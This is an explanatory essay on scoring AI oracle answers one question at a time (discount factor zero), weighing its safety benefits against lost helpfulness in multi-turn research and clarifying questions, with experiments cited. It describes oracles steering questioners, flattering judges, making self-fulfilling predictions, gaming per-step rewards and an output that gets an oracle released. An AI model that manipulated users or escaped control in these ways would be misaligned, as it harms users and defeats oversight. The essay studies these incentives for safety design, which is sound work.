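# Capability costs of scoring AI answers one question at a time

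## What it means to score each answer on its own

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined oracles as a way to limit what a very capable system could do to the world. The questioner is the person or program that asks the questions and reads the answers. Much ordinary software fits the definition of an oracle. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, count image recognition and machine translation as question answering. In image recognition, the picture is the question and the label is the answer. A chat assistant that cannot run code or send messages also fits.

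Developers often use reinforcement learning to train AI systems. The system produces an answer, a judge gives it a numerical score called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The judge may be a person, a program that checks the answer against a known result, or a second model that predicts human ratings.

There is little more to settle for a single question, but people usually ask several in a row. A session is a run of questions and answers with one questioner and a defined start and end, and it may hold dozens of questions. The third answer affects what the questioner asks fourth, and therefore the fourth score, which raises the question of whether any of that score should count in favour of the third answer. The part of a reward that training attributes to a particular answer is that answer's credit, and a scoring rule for sessions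 is largely a rule for assigning credit.

The usual choice in reinforcement learning is to credit each answer with its return, the sum of present and later rewards, with the later ones possibly discounted. Let rₜ be the reward for question t, and let γ, the discount factor, be a number from 0 to 1. The return for the answer to question t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

or, more compactly, the sum of γᵏ·rₜ₊ₖ over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where k is the number of questions ahead. With γ = 0.9, a reward three questions ahead counts for about 73% of its face value. With γ = 1 it counts in full. With γ = 0 every term after the first vanishes and Gₜ = rₜ, so each answer gets credit for its own score and for nothing else. That is per-question scoring.

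A designer can also cut the sum off after a fixed number of later questions, called the horizon. Per-question scoring has a horizon of 0. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to AI agents that work in steps. It describes the rule as discounting with γ = 0, or as an effective horizon of 1 because it also counts the present step.

Each answer is rewarded separately, no matter how long the reward takes to arrive. If someone asks an oracle for the price of a share a week from now, the judge has to wait a week before giving a reward, but the whole reward still goes to that one answer.

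### Credit and memory

A system scored one question at a time can still use what it learned earlier in the conversation. The diagrams that Everitt, Kumar and colleagues use to compare training schemes show separately what information a system has when it answers and what it is rewarded for. Setting γ to 0 changes only the reward, so the system may still read the whole conversation when it answers question seven. Suppose its second answer led the questioner to mention a penicillin allergy. A good seventh answer takes the allergy into account, and the seventh reward reflects that, but the second answer gets no reward for having drawn the allergy out.

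A developer could also do the opposite, wiping the transcript after every question but still crediting each answer with the full return. The system could not refer back to earlier questions, but training would still favour second answers that tended to come before high third scores. The system could therefore learn to influence its questioners without any record of having done so. Clearing the memory doesn't fix that problem, and it makes later answers worse.

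Some proposals instead give the oracle as much memory as possible. Under *Contest*, a 2019 forum post in which Stuart Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to put to an oracle, one commenter assumed that each question would include all earlier questions and answers, just to make the oracle's job easier. This is compatible with γ = 0 because the history is part of the question, and the system's credit depends on how well it answers that question.

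### Why the rule was proposed

A system that can only answer questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treated the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent reward maximiser. They supposed that at least one of its possible outputs would lead its users to release it, and that release would bring the highest possible reward. They started with this worst case because a solution to it should also cover easier cases. They proposed two designs.

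In the counterfactual oracle, an automatic system occasionally hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Manipulating a reader earns nothing because only unread answers can be rewarded.

The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list, such as yes and no, or the companies on a stock exchange. People do read the answer, so the design is safe only if no answer on the list is dangerous.

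Even if every answer on a list is safe, a sequence of them may not be. Suppose the operators are confident that no 5-bit message could do harm. There are 32 such messages. Two in a row make a 10-bit message, of which there are 1,024, and the operators have not judged all of those safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke work through this case with two oracles that each supply half of an answer, and they regard one oracle with a reward spread over several questions as a similar problem. Such an oracle might give answers that are each safe but dangerous in combination. They therefore require the reward to be "episodic", meaning that the oracle's objective covers only the reward for its next output. If there is a second oracle, the operators should settle the first one's reward before consulting the second.

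The paper makes this argument in its section on the low-bandwidth design, but its conclusion makes the safety of both designs conditional on episodic tasks. The counterfactual oracle needs this condition because an answer that people read earns nothing in its own round, but if later rounds counted, it could still earn reward by changing what happens in them. In *Contest*, Armstrong states the requirement for both designs. The oracle runs for a single episode, receives its reward by the end of it and faces no further questions until then. Armstrong's stated purpose is to avoid incentives for longer-term manipulation. An episode is normally one question, although the 2017 paper also lets a batch of questions share one hidden round and adds up their scores.

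This argument assumes that some output would free the oracle, and it doesn't measure how often a real system would exploit a sequence of answers. But there is a case for the rule even if the escape scenario is far-fetched, because a milder version of the argument needs no superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment under the post that an oracle with a stake in more than the current question has an incentive to get "an easier question 2". Any system that training has made good at raising its return could learn to do the same.

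Armstrong also recognized early on that these designs make an AI less useful, though nobody had yet measured by how much. He wrote that users can no longer ask whatever they like, and certainly cannot have long discussions to clarify terms.

### What the rule leaves alone

Per-question scoring removes the reward for influencing later questions, but a system can still be rewarded for influencing the outcome of the current one. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the prediction comes true. This involves only one question and one reward, so setting γ to 0 doesn't change the incentive.

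A small experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows how large such an effect can be. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. By the same formula, a published prediction of 10.5 would come exactly true (4.2 plus 6.3), so an oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would do best by giving that inflated figure. The counterfactual oracle learned only from rounds in which its predictions were hidden, and its error in those rounds fell to zero, meaning it learned to answer 6. Hiding some of the answers deals with self-fulfilling predictions, while episodic reward deals with sequences.

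An answer can make the questioner's own behaviour easier to predict. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks an expert system what would happen under each of several options, and argues that rewarding accuracy gives the system an incentive to push the decision-maker towards options with more predictable outcomes. Scoring each answer on its own also doesn't prevent flattery. If a judge prefers answers that agree with him, an agreeable falsehood scores well immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot fix this. They also concede that the method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the system will behave, so whether training on short-term reward produces a system with only short-term aims is a separate question.

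### How steering and honest help change the next question

Steering means choosing an answer for its effect on what the questioner later asks, believes or rewards, when that effect raises the score but doesn't serve the questioner. For example, a man might ask whether to fix his mortgage rate for two years or five. The answer depends on future interest rates and on how long he means to stay in the house, so even a careful reply might score only 0.6. His next question is likely to be just as open, and the answer to it scores 0.5. The oracle could instead say little about the choice and dwell on repayment tables, so that he next asks for the monthly payment on a loan of a given size. The thin first answer scores 0.2, but the second is arithmetic and scores 1.0. The total rises from 1.1 to 1.2, even though he still doesn't know which mortgage to take.

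A woman might write that her laptop keeps dying, meaning either that the battery runs flat or that the machine crashes. If the oracle guesses which she means, its answer scores 0.6 on average. Her follow-up question still leaves out the crucial fact, and the answer to it scores 0.5. If the oracle instead asks whether it happens when the laptop is plugged in, a judge who sees only that reply finds no solution in it and gives it 0.2. Her next message supplies the missing fact, and the oracle's next answer solves the problem and scores 1.0.

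The figures are invented and deliberately the same for both conversations. The direct answer has a return of 0.6 + 0.5γ and the alternative has a return of 0.2 + γ, so the alternative has the higher return when γ exceeds 0.8. At γ = 0.9, training favours both the clarifying question and the steering over the direct answer, by 1.10 to 1.05. At γ = 0, the direct answer has the higher return in both conversations, by 0.6 to 0.2. No value of γ encourages the clarifying question while discouraging the steering, because the training program receives only the scores, which don't measure whether the change of question helped the questioner.

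Real cases will not match so neatly. Some fields may offer large honest gains from later credit and few opportunities for steering, while others may offer the reverse, so anyone choosing a rule needs estimates of both.

The rule also does not forbid anything. When two answers score equally well now, γ = 0 favours neither, whatever they lead to. The rule does not automatically produce short-sighted behaviour either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained only to predict the next small piece of text learn to write coherent paragraphs. An oracle may likewise start out with a habit of asking clarifying questions, learned from records of human conversation. Per-question scoring gives no credit for the habit's later benefits, and in a case like the laptop, where the guess scores higher immediately, training will tend to remove the habit gradually.

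### Control incentives

Both examples rest on the idea of a control incentive, a feature of the training objective that makes influence over some part of the world raise the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define it formally in *Agent Incentives* by two conditions. Control over the thing in question must be useful for the reward, and the system must be able to exert that control through its decisions. Their example is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Users' opinions before and after seeing the posts both affect clicks, but the program can change only the later ones. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so the program may earn more reward by recommending posts that stir users up. If opinions did not affect clicks, the posts might still change them as a side effect, but the program would have no incentive to change them.

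Every answer an oracle gives can influence the next question, whatever the scoring rule. This influence helps the oracle earn reward only if the next score counts towards the present answer's credit, and with γ = 0 it does not. Farquhar and colleagues prove a result of this form, showing that ordinary reinforcement learning creates incentives to control all later states and rewards, while their rule confines those incentives to the present step. The judge of the present answer belongs to that step, so the oracle still has an incentive to flatter the judge. This kind of analysis can establish that an incentive exists but, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot compare the strength of different incentives. A designer therefore cannot use it to decide whether preventing the oracle from steering later questions is worth the help lost.

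For the recommender, Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest a more selective remedy, which is to base the reward on the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences would predict. The program then gains nothing by changing the user's mind, but still gains by showing posts that the user already likes. This works because manipulation raises the reward by changing the user's opinions, while good service raises it through the choice of posts. In the mortgage and laptop conversations, however, the clarifying question and the steering both raise the return by changing the next question, so setting γ = 0 removes the incentive for both.

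## How the loss arises in multi-step research help

Suppose an analyst at a school district wants to know whether air filters in classrooms would reduce sick days. Over an afternoon she asks an oracle six questions:

1. What research exists on classroom filters and pupils' health?
2. Which of those studies measured absence?
3. How did each study count a day of absence?
4. Which studies had a fair comparison group?
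5. How large is the effect across the sound studies?
6. Would it hold in the district's own buildings?

A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. Under per-question scoring, an answer that makes the other five questions easier gets no extra credit. Whether the analyst loses anything as a result depends on how the questions are connected.

### When nothing is lost

Let x be the situation when a question arrives, meaning the question and the conversation so far, and let a be an answer to it. The total score from that point on is

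r(x, a) + W(x, a)

where r is the score for this answer and W is the expected sum of all later scores. Per-question scoring trains the oracle to maximise r alone. If W is the same whichever answer the oracle gives, the answer with the highest r also has the highest total. The same reasoning applies to each of the six questions, so the rule costs nothing.

W stays the same if the answer changes neither the later questions nor how well the oracle can answer them. The investigation's value must also equal the sum of the scores for its individual answers. A list of unrelated lookups comes close to meeting these conditions. If the analyst had written down six requests in advance, each for the sample size of a different study, an excellent answer to one would not affect the others.

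The rule can also be harmless when W does vary. A complete and accurate list of studies may be both the best answer to question 1 and the best preparation for the rest. A loss requires a conflict between an answer g that scores best now and an answer b that scores lower now but leads to higher scores later. The loss is W(x, b) − W(x, g), minus the difference in current scores, r(x, g) − r(x, b). Suppose that adding each study's definition of absence clutters answer 2 and lowers its score by 0.1, but raises the scores on questions 3 and 5 by 0.2 each. Per-question scoring then loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

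A designer can look for such conflicts before training by taking a recorded session, swapping one answer for an alternative, and having a user simulator (a language model that plays the questioner) continue each version many times. The difference between the two versions' average later scores estimates the difference in W, but the estimate is only as good as the simulator's imitation of real questioners.

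### Three ways an answer can pay off later

An answer can change what the analyst asks next. If the reply to question 1 is simply that most studies find a benefit, it may score 0.9, and she may go straight to asking about prices. A reply that focuses on why the studies disagree may score only 0.8 but lead her to ask how they counted absence, which she needs to know. The clarifying question about the laptop and the steering in the mortgage conversation work the same way.

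An answer can also gather information that only later answers use. While finding the studies that measured absence, the oracle could record their comparison groups as well. This helps little with question 2, but it saves work on question 4 and may prevent a mistake. If the analyst fixes all six questions in advance, crediting an early answer for its effect on later ones can reward this preparation without rewarding influence over what she asks. Some risk remains, because an early answer might still lower the judge's standard for a later one.

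Reading a long document is a clear example of such preparation. *TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read a document in chunks because it is too long to read at once. After each chunk the model rewrites a short memory, and at the end it answers a question from the memory alone. A good note on chunk 2 has no value until then. If every note gets the final result as its score, one bad note can spoil the answer and lower the score of all the good ones. The method therefore multiplies the final result, 0 or 1, by a separate score for each note. That score is the average probability that the same model would assign to the note's words if it saw only the relevant parts of the chunk. A note still gets 0 when the final answer is wrong, so this isn't per-question scoring. The paper reports better results than strong baselines on seven benchmarks with two small models.

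Finally, the value may appear only in the finished product. If the school board wants a sound recommendation and nobody marks the intermediate answers, the first five rewards are all zero, and training with γ = 0 gives the oracle no signal about those five answers. Full credit is also imperfect here. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that search and write reports, describes how a final reward can give too much credit to the last step or too little to a decisive early one. Some developers therefore combine a score for each turn with a share of the final reward.

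### When the best next step is nearly good enough

Even where later steps matter, always taking the best next step may lose only a limited amount. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, proved a guarantee of this kind for a setting in which a planner picks items one at a time and sees each item's hidden state only after picking it. One example is placing sensors that may turn out to be broken. In the filter investigation, the items could be sources to consult, and the hidden state of a source is what it contains.

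Write ψ for everything observed so far and Δ(e | ψ) for the expected gain in value from picking item e next. The greedy policy always picks the item with the largest Δ. A perfectly trained oracle with γ = 0 would do the same if each question asked which source to consult next and the judge scored the reply by its expected gain. The guarantee needs two conditions:

- **Adaptive monotonicity:** Δ(e | ψ) ≥ 0, so no pick does harm on average.
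- **Adaptive submodularity:** Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all of ψ and possibly more. A source never becomes more valuable, on average, because of what the planner has already read.

Under these conditions, k greedy picks achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best possible policy with k picks, even if that policy plans any number of picks ahead. Because returns diminish, any k further picks can add at most k times the best single gain available now. Each greedy pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best policy. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

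The result extends to sessions of different lengths. A session of ℓ greedy picks achieves at least a 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) share of what k perfectly planned picks would, so twelve greedy consultations achieve at least 86% of what six perfectly planned ones would. If steps are misjudged, so that each pick is only sure to achieve at least half the best available gain, the guarantee for sessions of equal length falls to 39%.

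Finding as many relevant studies as possible fits these conditions well, since searches overlap and each new one tends to turn up fewer unseen papers. The real loss may also be much smaller than 37%. For the simpler case where the contents of every source are known in advance, Golovin and Krause give a bound that a designer can calculate. The best set of k items is worth no more than the current set plus the k largest gains still available. Suppose six greedy searches found 20 studies, and the six most productive remaining searches would each add 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 on their own. Then no six searches could have found more than 27, so the greedy choice achieved at least 74% of the maximum.

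The guarantee doesn't cover the analyst's whole afternoon of questions. Golovin and Krause assume that picking an item reveals its state without changing it, but an answer can change what the analyst believes and asks. They also exclude items that are worth more together than separately.

### Two facts that are useless apart

Suppose the published raw data from one trial of classroom filters label the two groups of classrooms only as 0 and 1. The data file shows which group had fewer absences, and a separate codebook shows which group had the filters. The analyst wants to know whether the classrooms with filters had fewer absences. At the start, every combination of labels and results is equally likely.

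If she guesses, she is right half the time. Opening only the codebook doesn't help, because she learns that group 1 had the filters but not how group 1 did. Neither does opening only the data file. With both files she is right every time. Each file adds nothing to her chance of being right by itself, but adds 0.5 once she has read the other. Its value therefore rises with what she has already read, which violates adaptive submodularity.

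Suppose there is also a press release that reports the correct direction 60% of the time. It raises her chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.6, so an oracle scored on immediate gain recommends it first. If she has time for only two sources, the second adds nothing, whichever one she opens, and she finishes at 0.6 instead of 1.0. The greedy choice achieves a fifth of the available gain, far below 63%. With a press release that is right 51% of the time, it would achieve only a fiftieth, so no fixed percentage can be guaranteed in cases like this.

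Changing the score can help. A judge who rewards ruling out possibilities would give the codebook credit immediately, because either file rules out two of the four possible combinations of labels and results. Golovin and Krause prove that a measure of this kind, the probability of the hypotheses ruled out, satisfies their conditions. But this score can also mislead, because it rewards settling details that have no bearing on the filters. A judge could instead reward the codebook directly, but would have to predict that it will matter.

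Giving full credit for later results would favour the two files, provided that training ever tried them together. That is easy with two files, but Golovin and Krause also construct "treasure hunting" problems, in which the states of groups of items together reveal where the reward is. They show that no efficient algorithm can come close to the best policy on all such problems, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Some of the gap between a γ = 0 oracle and a perfect planner would therefore remain under any scoring rule.

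### How large one question should be

The analyst could instead have asked one question, "Would filters reduce sick days in our schools, and how do you know?" The oracle would find the studies, compare them, and submit one report for one score. That score would credit every part of the report, including the early work that made the conclusion possible. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1 within a task, so a reward at the end counts in full for every word that led to it. If the analyst splits the same project into six questions with γ = 0 between them, the score for each answer gives no credit to the answers before it.

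The effect of setting γ to 0 therefore depends largely on what the designer counts as one question. In the trial with coded groups, a single request for "the data and whatever is needed to read it" makes the two files one item worth 0.5, which is more than the press release scores. Boundaries between questions do the least damage where work on one question adds little value to the others. Questions 2 to 4 all draw on the same reading and could become one request for a table of studies, while question 6 depends mostly on facts about the district's buildings and could stand alone.

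Larger units of work are harder to judge. A judge can check one definition of absence against one paper in minutes, but a full report may rest on forty papers and many small choices. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. They also suspect that a chain of actions with responses in between is harder to evaluate than a single action of the same length, because each response may change what the system does next. By that reasoning, a report based on twenty searches needs more scrutiny than an equally long report based on one document.

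A large unit can also contain a harmful plan. An oracle writing the whole report could choose an unusual definition of absence because it makes the effect look large, then present that effect as the main finding, and both choices would raise the report's single score. With separate questions and γ = 0, the answer about definitions earns nothing from the size of the effect two questions later, so training gives the oracle no incentive to distort it. Farquhar and colleagues add that a step should be safely smaller than one in which the system could do unacceptable harm. That may allow long steps for weak systems, but for strongly superhuman ones they expect the limit to be tight and its exact size to be uncertain.

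This favours the largest unit that the judge can check. For the analyst, that might be a table of studies with quotations from each paper, which a specialist could verify line by line.

### Experiments with coding and search agents

Several recent experiments compare ways of giving credit to the steps of a longer task. None of them isolates the effect of setting γ to 0 between steps, so their evidence about per-question scoring is indirect. Most of the systems can also run searches, so they are agents rather than strict oracles.

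*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which an agent writes a short Python function with a simulated colleague. The agent sees a vague description and has up to ten rounds to find out the missing details. It is rewarded only at the end, and only if the function passes all ten hidden tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, succeeded on 6.9% of tasks when it had to answer immediately and 22.4% when it could talk first. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 16.2% to 40.4%.

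Zhou and colleagues then trained the small model in two ways. Training it on whole conversations, to prefer successful ones to failures, raised its success rate to 34.4%. Their own method first trains a critic, a second model that scores each turn. The critic learns from pairs of conversations to give the turns in the better one a higher total score. The small model then learns, one turn at a time, to prefer replies that the critic scores highly, which raised its success rate to 40.4%. So a model can learn turn by turn and still do well on the whole task, as long as each turn's score reflects its later value. However, the critic learned that value from final outcomes, so it may also reward the first half of an undesired plan.

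The critic also had access to the finished solution during training. Without that access, success was 31.2%, lower than with whole-conversation training. Scores for single turns are only useful if the judge has enough information to set them, and open research has no finished solution to provide.

Step-level scores did less well in a broader comparison of search agents. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used four published methods to train agents on the same 9,000 questions, then tested them on 4,125 others. Search-R1 credits every step with the final result. GiGPO also compares steps taken from similar situations in different attempts, while Tree-GRPO compares branches that split off from the same attempt. IGPO rewards each search for raising the model's probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct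 answers in five settings, which combine three base models with two formats for calling the search tool.

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
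| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Whole-task credit alone came first in three settings. Results varied most for IGPO, which comes closest to scoring each step on its own. Zhao and colleagues attribute its worst result to a base model whose probability estimates were too poor to use as a score. IGPO's reward for every search also seems to have encouraged agents to search for the sake of searching. On a further 2,000 questions, agents trained with IGPO averaged 3.0 searches, and 40% of what they retrieved overlapped with earlier results, compared with 2.0 searches and 4% overlap for Search-R1 agents.

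The gaps between the four methods are smaller than the gain from completing the document collection. The standard collection lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, and training on a completed one improved results by 2 to 6 points. All four methods also keep the final result in the reward, so comparing them can't show what happens without it. *TRACE* (2026) tests turn-level credit on longer research tasks, but it gives its controlled variants the same final reward, so it can't show this either.

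The closest experiment to γ = 0 is a small one, *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions that draw on several documents, with at most three turns per question. It rewarded each reading turn only for its own information gain, the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer, and gave that turn no credit for later rewards. It scored the final answer separately by its word overlap with the correct one. This model reached an overlap score of 0.518, against a peak of 0.430 for a model rewarded only at the end.

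Most of that advantage arose because the comparison run broke down. After 50 training steps, both models scored about 0.43. The outcome-only model then began to produce malformed answers and ended at zero, while the other kept improving. Dou compared attempts in groups of only two, and when both attempts received the same penalty, training had no difference to learn from. The experiment does show that scoring steps separately can train a working multi-step reader when each document's contribution is visible at once. This method wouldn't help with the coded trial, where information gain gives no credit for the first file and all of it for the second. The score also requires the correct answer in advance, which the analyst's judge would not have.

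Other studies reduce the credit that steps receive for later results without removing it. In *ProCredit* (2026), raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 1 added about 3, 10 and 13 points to the task score for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. A γ of 0.95 is a mild discount, since a step six turns before the end still receives 74% of the final reward. It lowers scores partly because each extra turn reduces the credit for all earlier ones, which encourages agents to finish too soon. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also found that search performance fell when credit reached back over too few turns.

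Discounting can help when the aim is to finish quickly. In *GEM* (2025), a model had to find a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. Lower values of the discount factor γ moved it towards binary search, which halves the range each time and needs about 5.6 guesses. With γ = 0 and a reward only for a correct guess, that benefit would disappear, because every first guess has the same 1-in-50 chance of being right and starting in the middle would earn no more than starting anywhere else.

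None of these experiments measures help given to a human researcher. The colleague in the coding task is a language model that has the finished code, and the search agents answer questions with known answers. The analyst may misunderstand an answer, change her mind about what matters or give up halfway, and nobody has the correct report to compare hers with. The results make a loss plausible where steps depend on one another, but they don't show how large the analyst's loss would be.

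A direct test would be to train two copies of an oracle, one with γ = 0 and one with γ = 1, using the same judge and the same kinds of question. Researchers would use them for matched investigations, and specialists would grade the finished reports without knowing which copy each researcher had used. The specialists would need to check the reports against the original studies, because the γ = 1 copy might otherwise earn better grades by leading researchers to questions with easy, impressive answers.

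## Measuring the loss in clarifying and follow-up questions

Researchers can get closer to that direct test with clarifying questions, because a conversation of two or three turns is easy to simulate and they can decide in advance what the questioner really wants. Several teams have trained models with rewards that account for different amounts of the conversation ahead. Their results roughly quantify the choice in the laptop example, where the oracle could either guess what the woman meant or ask her.

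### Why a rater who sees one turn prefers a guess

Developers of chat assistants usually collect ratings by showing a person the conversation so far and several candidate replies, then asking which is best. The rating applies only to that reply and can't depend on what happens afterwards, so this is per-question scoring with γ = 0.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants rarely ask clarifying questions because their answers are scored one question at a time. One example is "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with two soccer players in the Saudi league, while Gemini named an American football quarterback. A rater who was thinking of soccer would consider GPT-4's answer complete. A reply that asks which sport the questioner means contains no answer, so to rank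 it first, the rater would have to imagine what the questioner would say next and whether the model would then answer correctly. Raters who were thinking of American football would disagree about GPT-4's reply, but the usual practice is to keep only the majority's choice, so a guess at the most common meaning tends to win.

Automatic judges can have the same preference. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to a request for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied a function, which also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, though the user hadn't asked for either. The other asked what the user wanted. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the finished function. A score for correct code gave both replies zero, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. Only scores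 that accounted for later turns were clearly higher for the question. This single example was chosen as an illustration, but it shows how a sensible measure of the current reply can fail to capture the value of asking.

### Waiting for the second answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose double-turn preference labels, which compare replies by their results one exchange later. Suppose k users type the same words but expect different answers y₁ to yₖ. If the model asks a clarifying question, each simulated user replies according to what they meant, and the model then answers. The question's score is the share of users who receive the answer they expected, while a direct answer's score is the share of users who expected that answer.

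If a soccer fan and an American football fan both ask the same question about "football", a correct answer about soccer scores 1/2. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model then answers both fans correctly, and 1/2 if it gets one wrong. Ties go to the direct answer, so the labels favour asking only when it leads to more correct answers.

The experiment used three small models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B, and questions that people typed into Google. The test set had 1,960 questions, of which 788 had one accepted answer and 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 answers on average. Each model first learned to write clarifying questions from examples. It then produced six candidate questions for each query, and further training taught it to prefer the better ones.

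The single-turn and double-turn versions used the same candidates but ranked them differently. For the single-turn labels, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies ranked the candidates without seeing what followed. For the double-turn labels, the ranking depended on how many simulated users ended up with the right answer.

The table gives F1 scores on all test questions. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of the expected answers it found. GPT-4 simulated the users in the test.

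| Model's behaviour and training | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Across the three models, double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by 4.5, 5.6 and 4.4 points, which the paper describes as a gain of 4–5%. Single-turn labels helped Llama2 but made almost no difference to the other two models.

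These gains measure only the loss from choosing a worse question, because all six candidates were questions and the trained models always asked. They don't include the loss from guessing when the model should have asked, which is the problem in the laptop example.

The labels differ in what they measure as well as in how many turns they cover. The reward model scored general quality, while the double-turn method checked answers against a list of correct ones, so some of the gain may come from having that list.

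The simulated users also complicate the measurement. Double-turn labels brought a gain of about 7 points on questions with a single accepted answer, but only 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous ones, where clarification should matter most. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that asking can help a model find the right answer even when the meaning is clear. But the simulated users already knew the answer they wanted. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, though a reply can hint at an answer without stating it. A real questioner usually doesn't know the answer, so can't give such hints.

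Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained three models to choose between asking and answering. The right choice was to answer directly if the question was clear and the model's answer would be correct, and to ask otherwise. The models chose correctly 61.9%, 59.2% and 64.1% of the time. The paper reports a 3% improvement over existing methods, which is close to the average of the models' leads over the best alternative (1.8, 3.6 and 4.1 points). But for Llama3 and Gemma, the best alternative was choosing at random while asking as often as the trained model did. The trained models' overall F1 scores were 24.3, 29.1 and 24.6, well below those of the models that always asked. The paper didn't include a single-turn version of these models, so the 3% doesn't measure the effect of extending credit beyond a single turn.

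### Looking up to three turns ahead

CollabLLM, the training method of Wu and colleagues, comes closer to isolating that effect. Its multiturn-aware reward scores a reply by simulating what might follow. If h is the conversation so far, m is a candidate reply and f is a simulated continuation of at most w further turns, the reward is

MR(m) = average of R(h, m, f) over the simulated continuations

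R scores the whole conversation up to that point. It adds a measure of task success to a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, then subtracts a penalty for length. The main experiments used w = 2 and three continuations per reply.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It received a hidden goal, such as a finished article, and instructions to make vague requests at first, put in little effort and occasionally make mistakes. The assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks were editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems.

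For document editing, Wu and colleagues trained versions with windows of 1, 2 and 3 turns and compared them with three versions trained on immediate rewards. One immediate reward was a language model's rating of helpfulness, and another measured only success at the task. The third used the full formula for R with w = 0, so it differed from the look-ahead versions only in window length. Competing replies share the same history h, so any difference between their scores at w = 0 comes from the present reply, which in effect makes this per-question scoring.

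All three look-ahead versions produced documents closer to the target, used less text and were rated more interactive than the immediate-reward versions. Longer windows generally did better, but Wu and colleagues judged two turns the best compromise between performance and the cost of simulation. The documents' closeness to the target is the most useful of these results. An assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets top marks for interactivity, so that rating partly rewards asking questions whether or not they help.

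The paper's best-known figure, an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, combines the benefit of looking ahead with the benefit of being trained at all. It compares CollabLLM with the same base model, which had no further training on these tasks and was given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The score for document similarity rose from 35.0 to 36.8, the share of code that passed its tests from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. These are relative gains of about 5%, 18% and 32%, and 18.5% is their average. A version trained with w = 0 might have achieved some of the same improvement.

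### What users gained and what extra questions cost

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited online. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with CollabLLM, the base model or the prompted base model, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the base model. It also took 15.6% less time than the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. About 57% of participants rated their CollabLLM document as very good, compared with 39% for the base model.

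The CollabLLM user study suggests that people can benefit from an assistant that asks more questions, even one trained with simulated users. The study had no group using a model trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from training on longer-term rewards. Some participants also complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

A separate test shows the downside of asking more often. Wu and colleagues tested the coding-trained version on Abg-CoQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer when it is clear.

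| Model | Correct on ambiguous questions | Correct on clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

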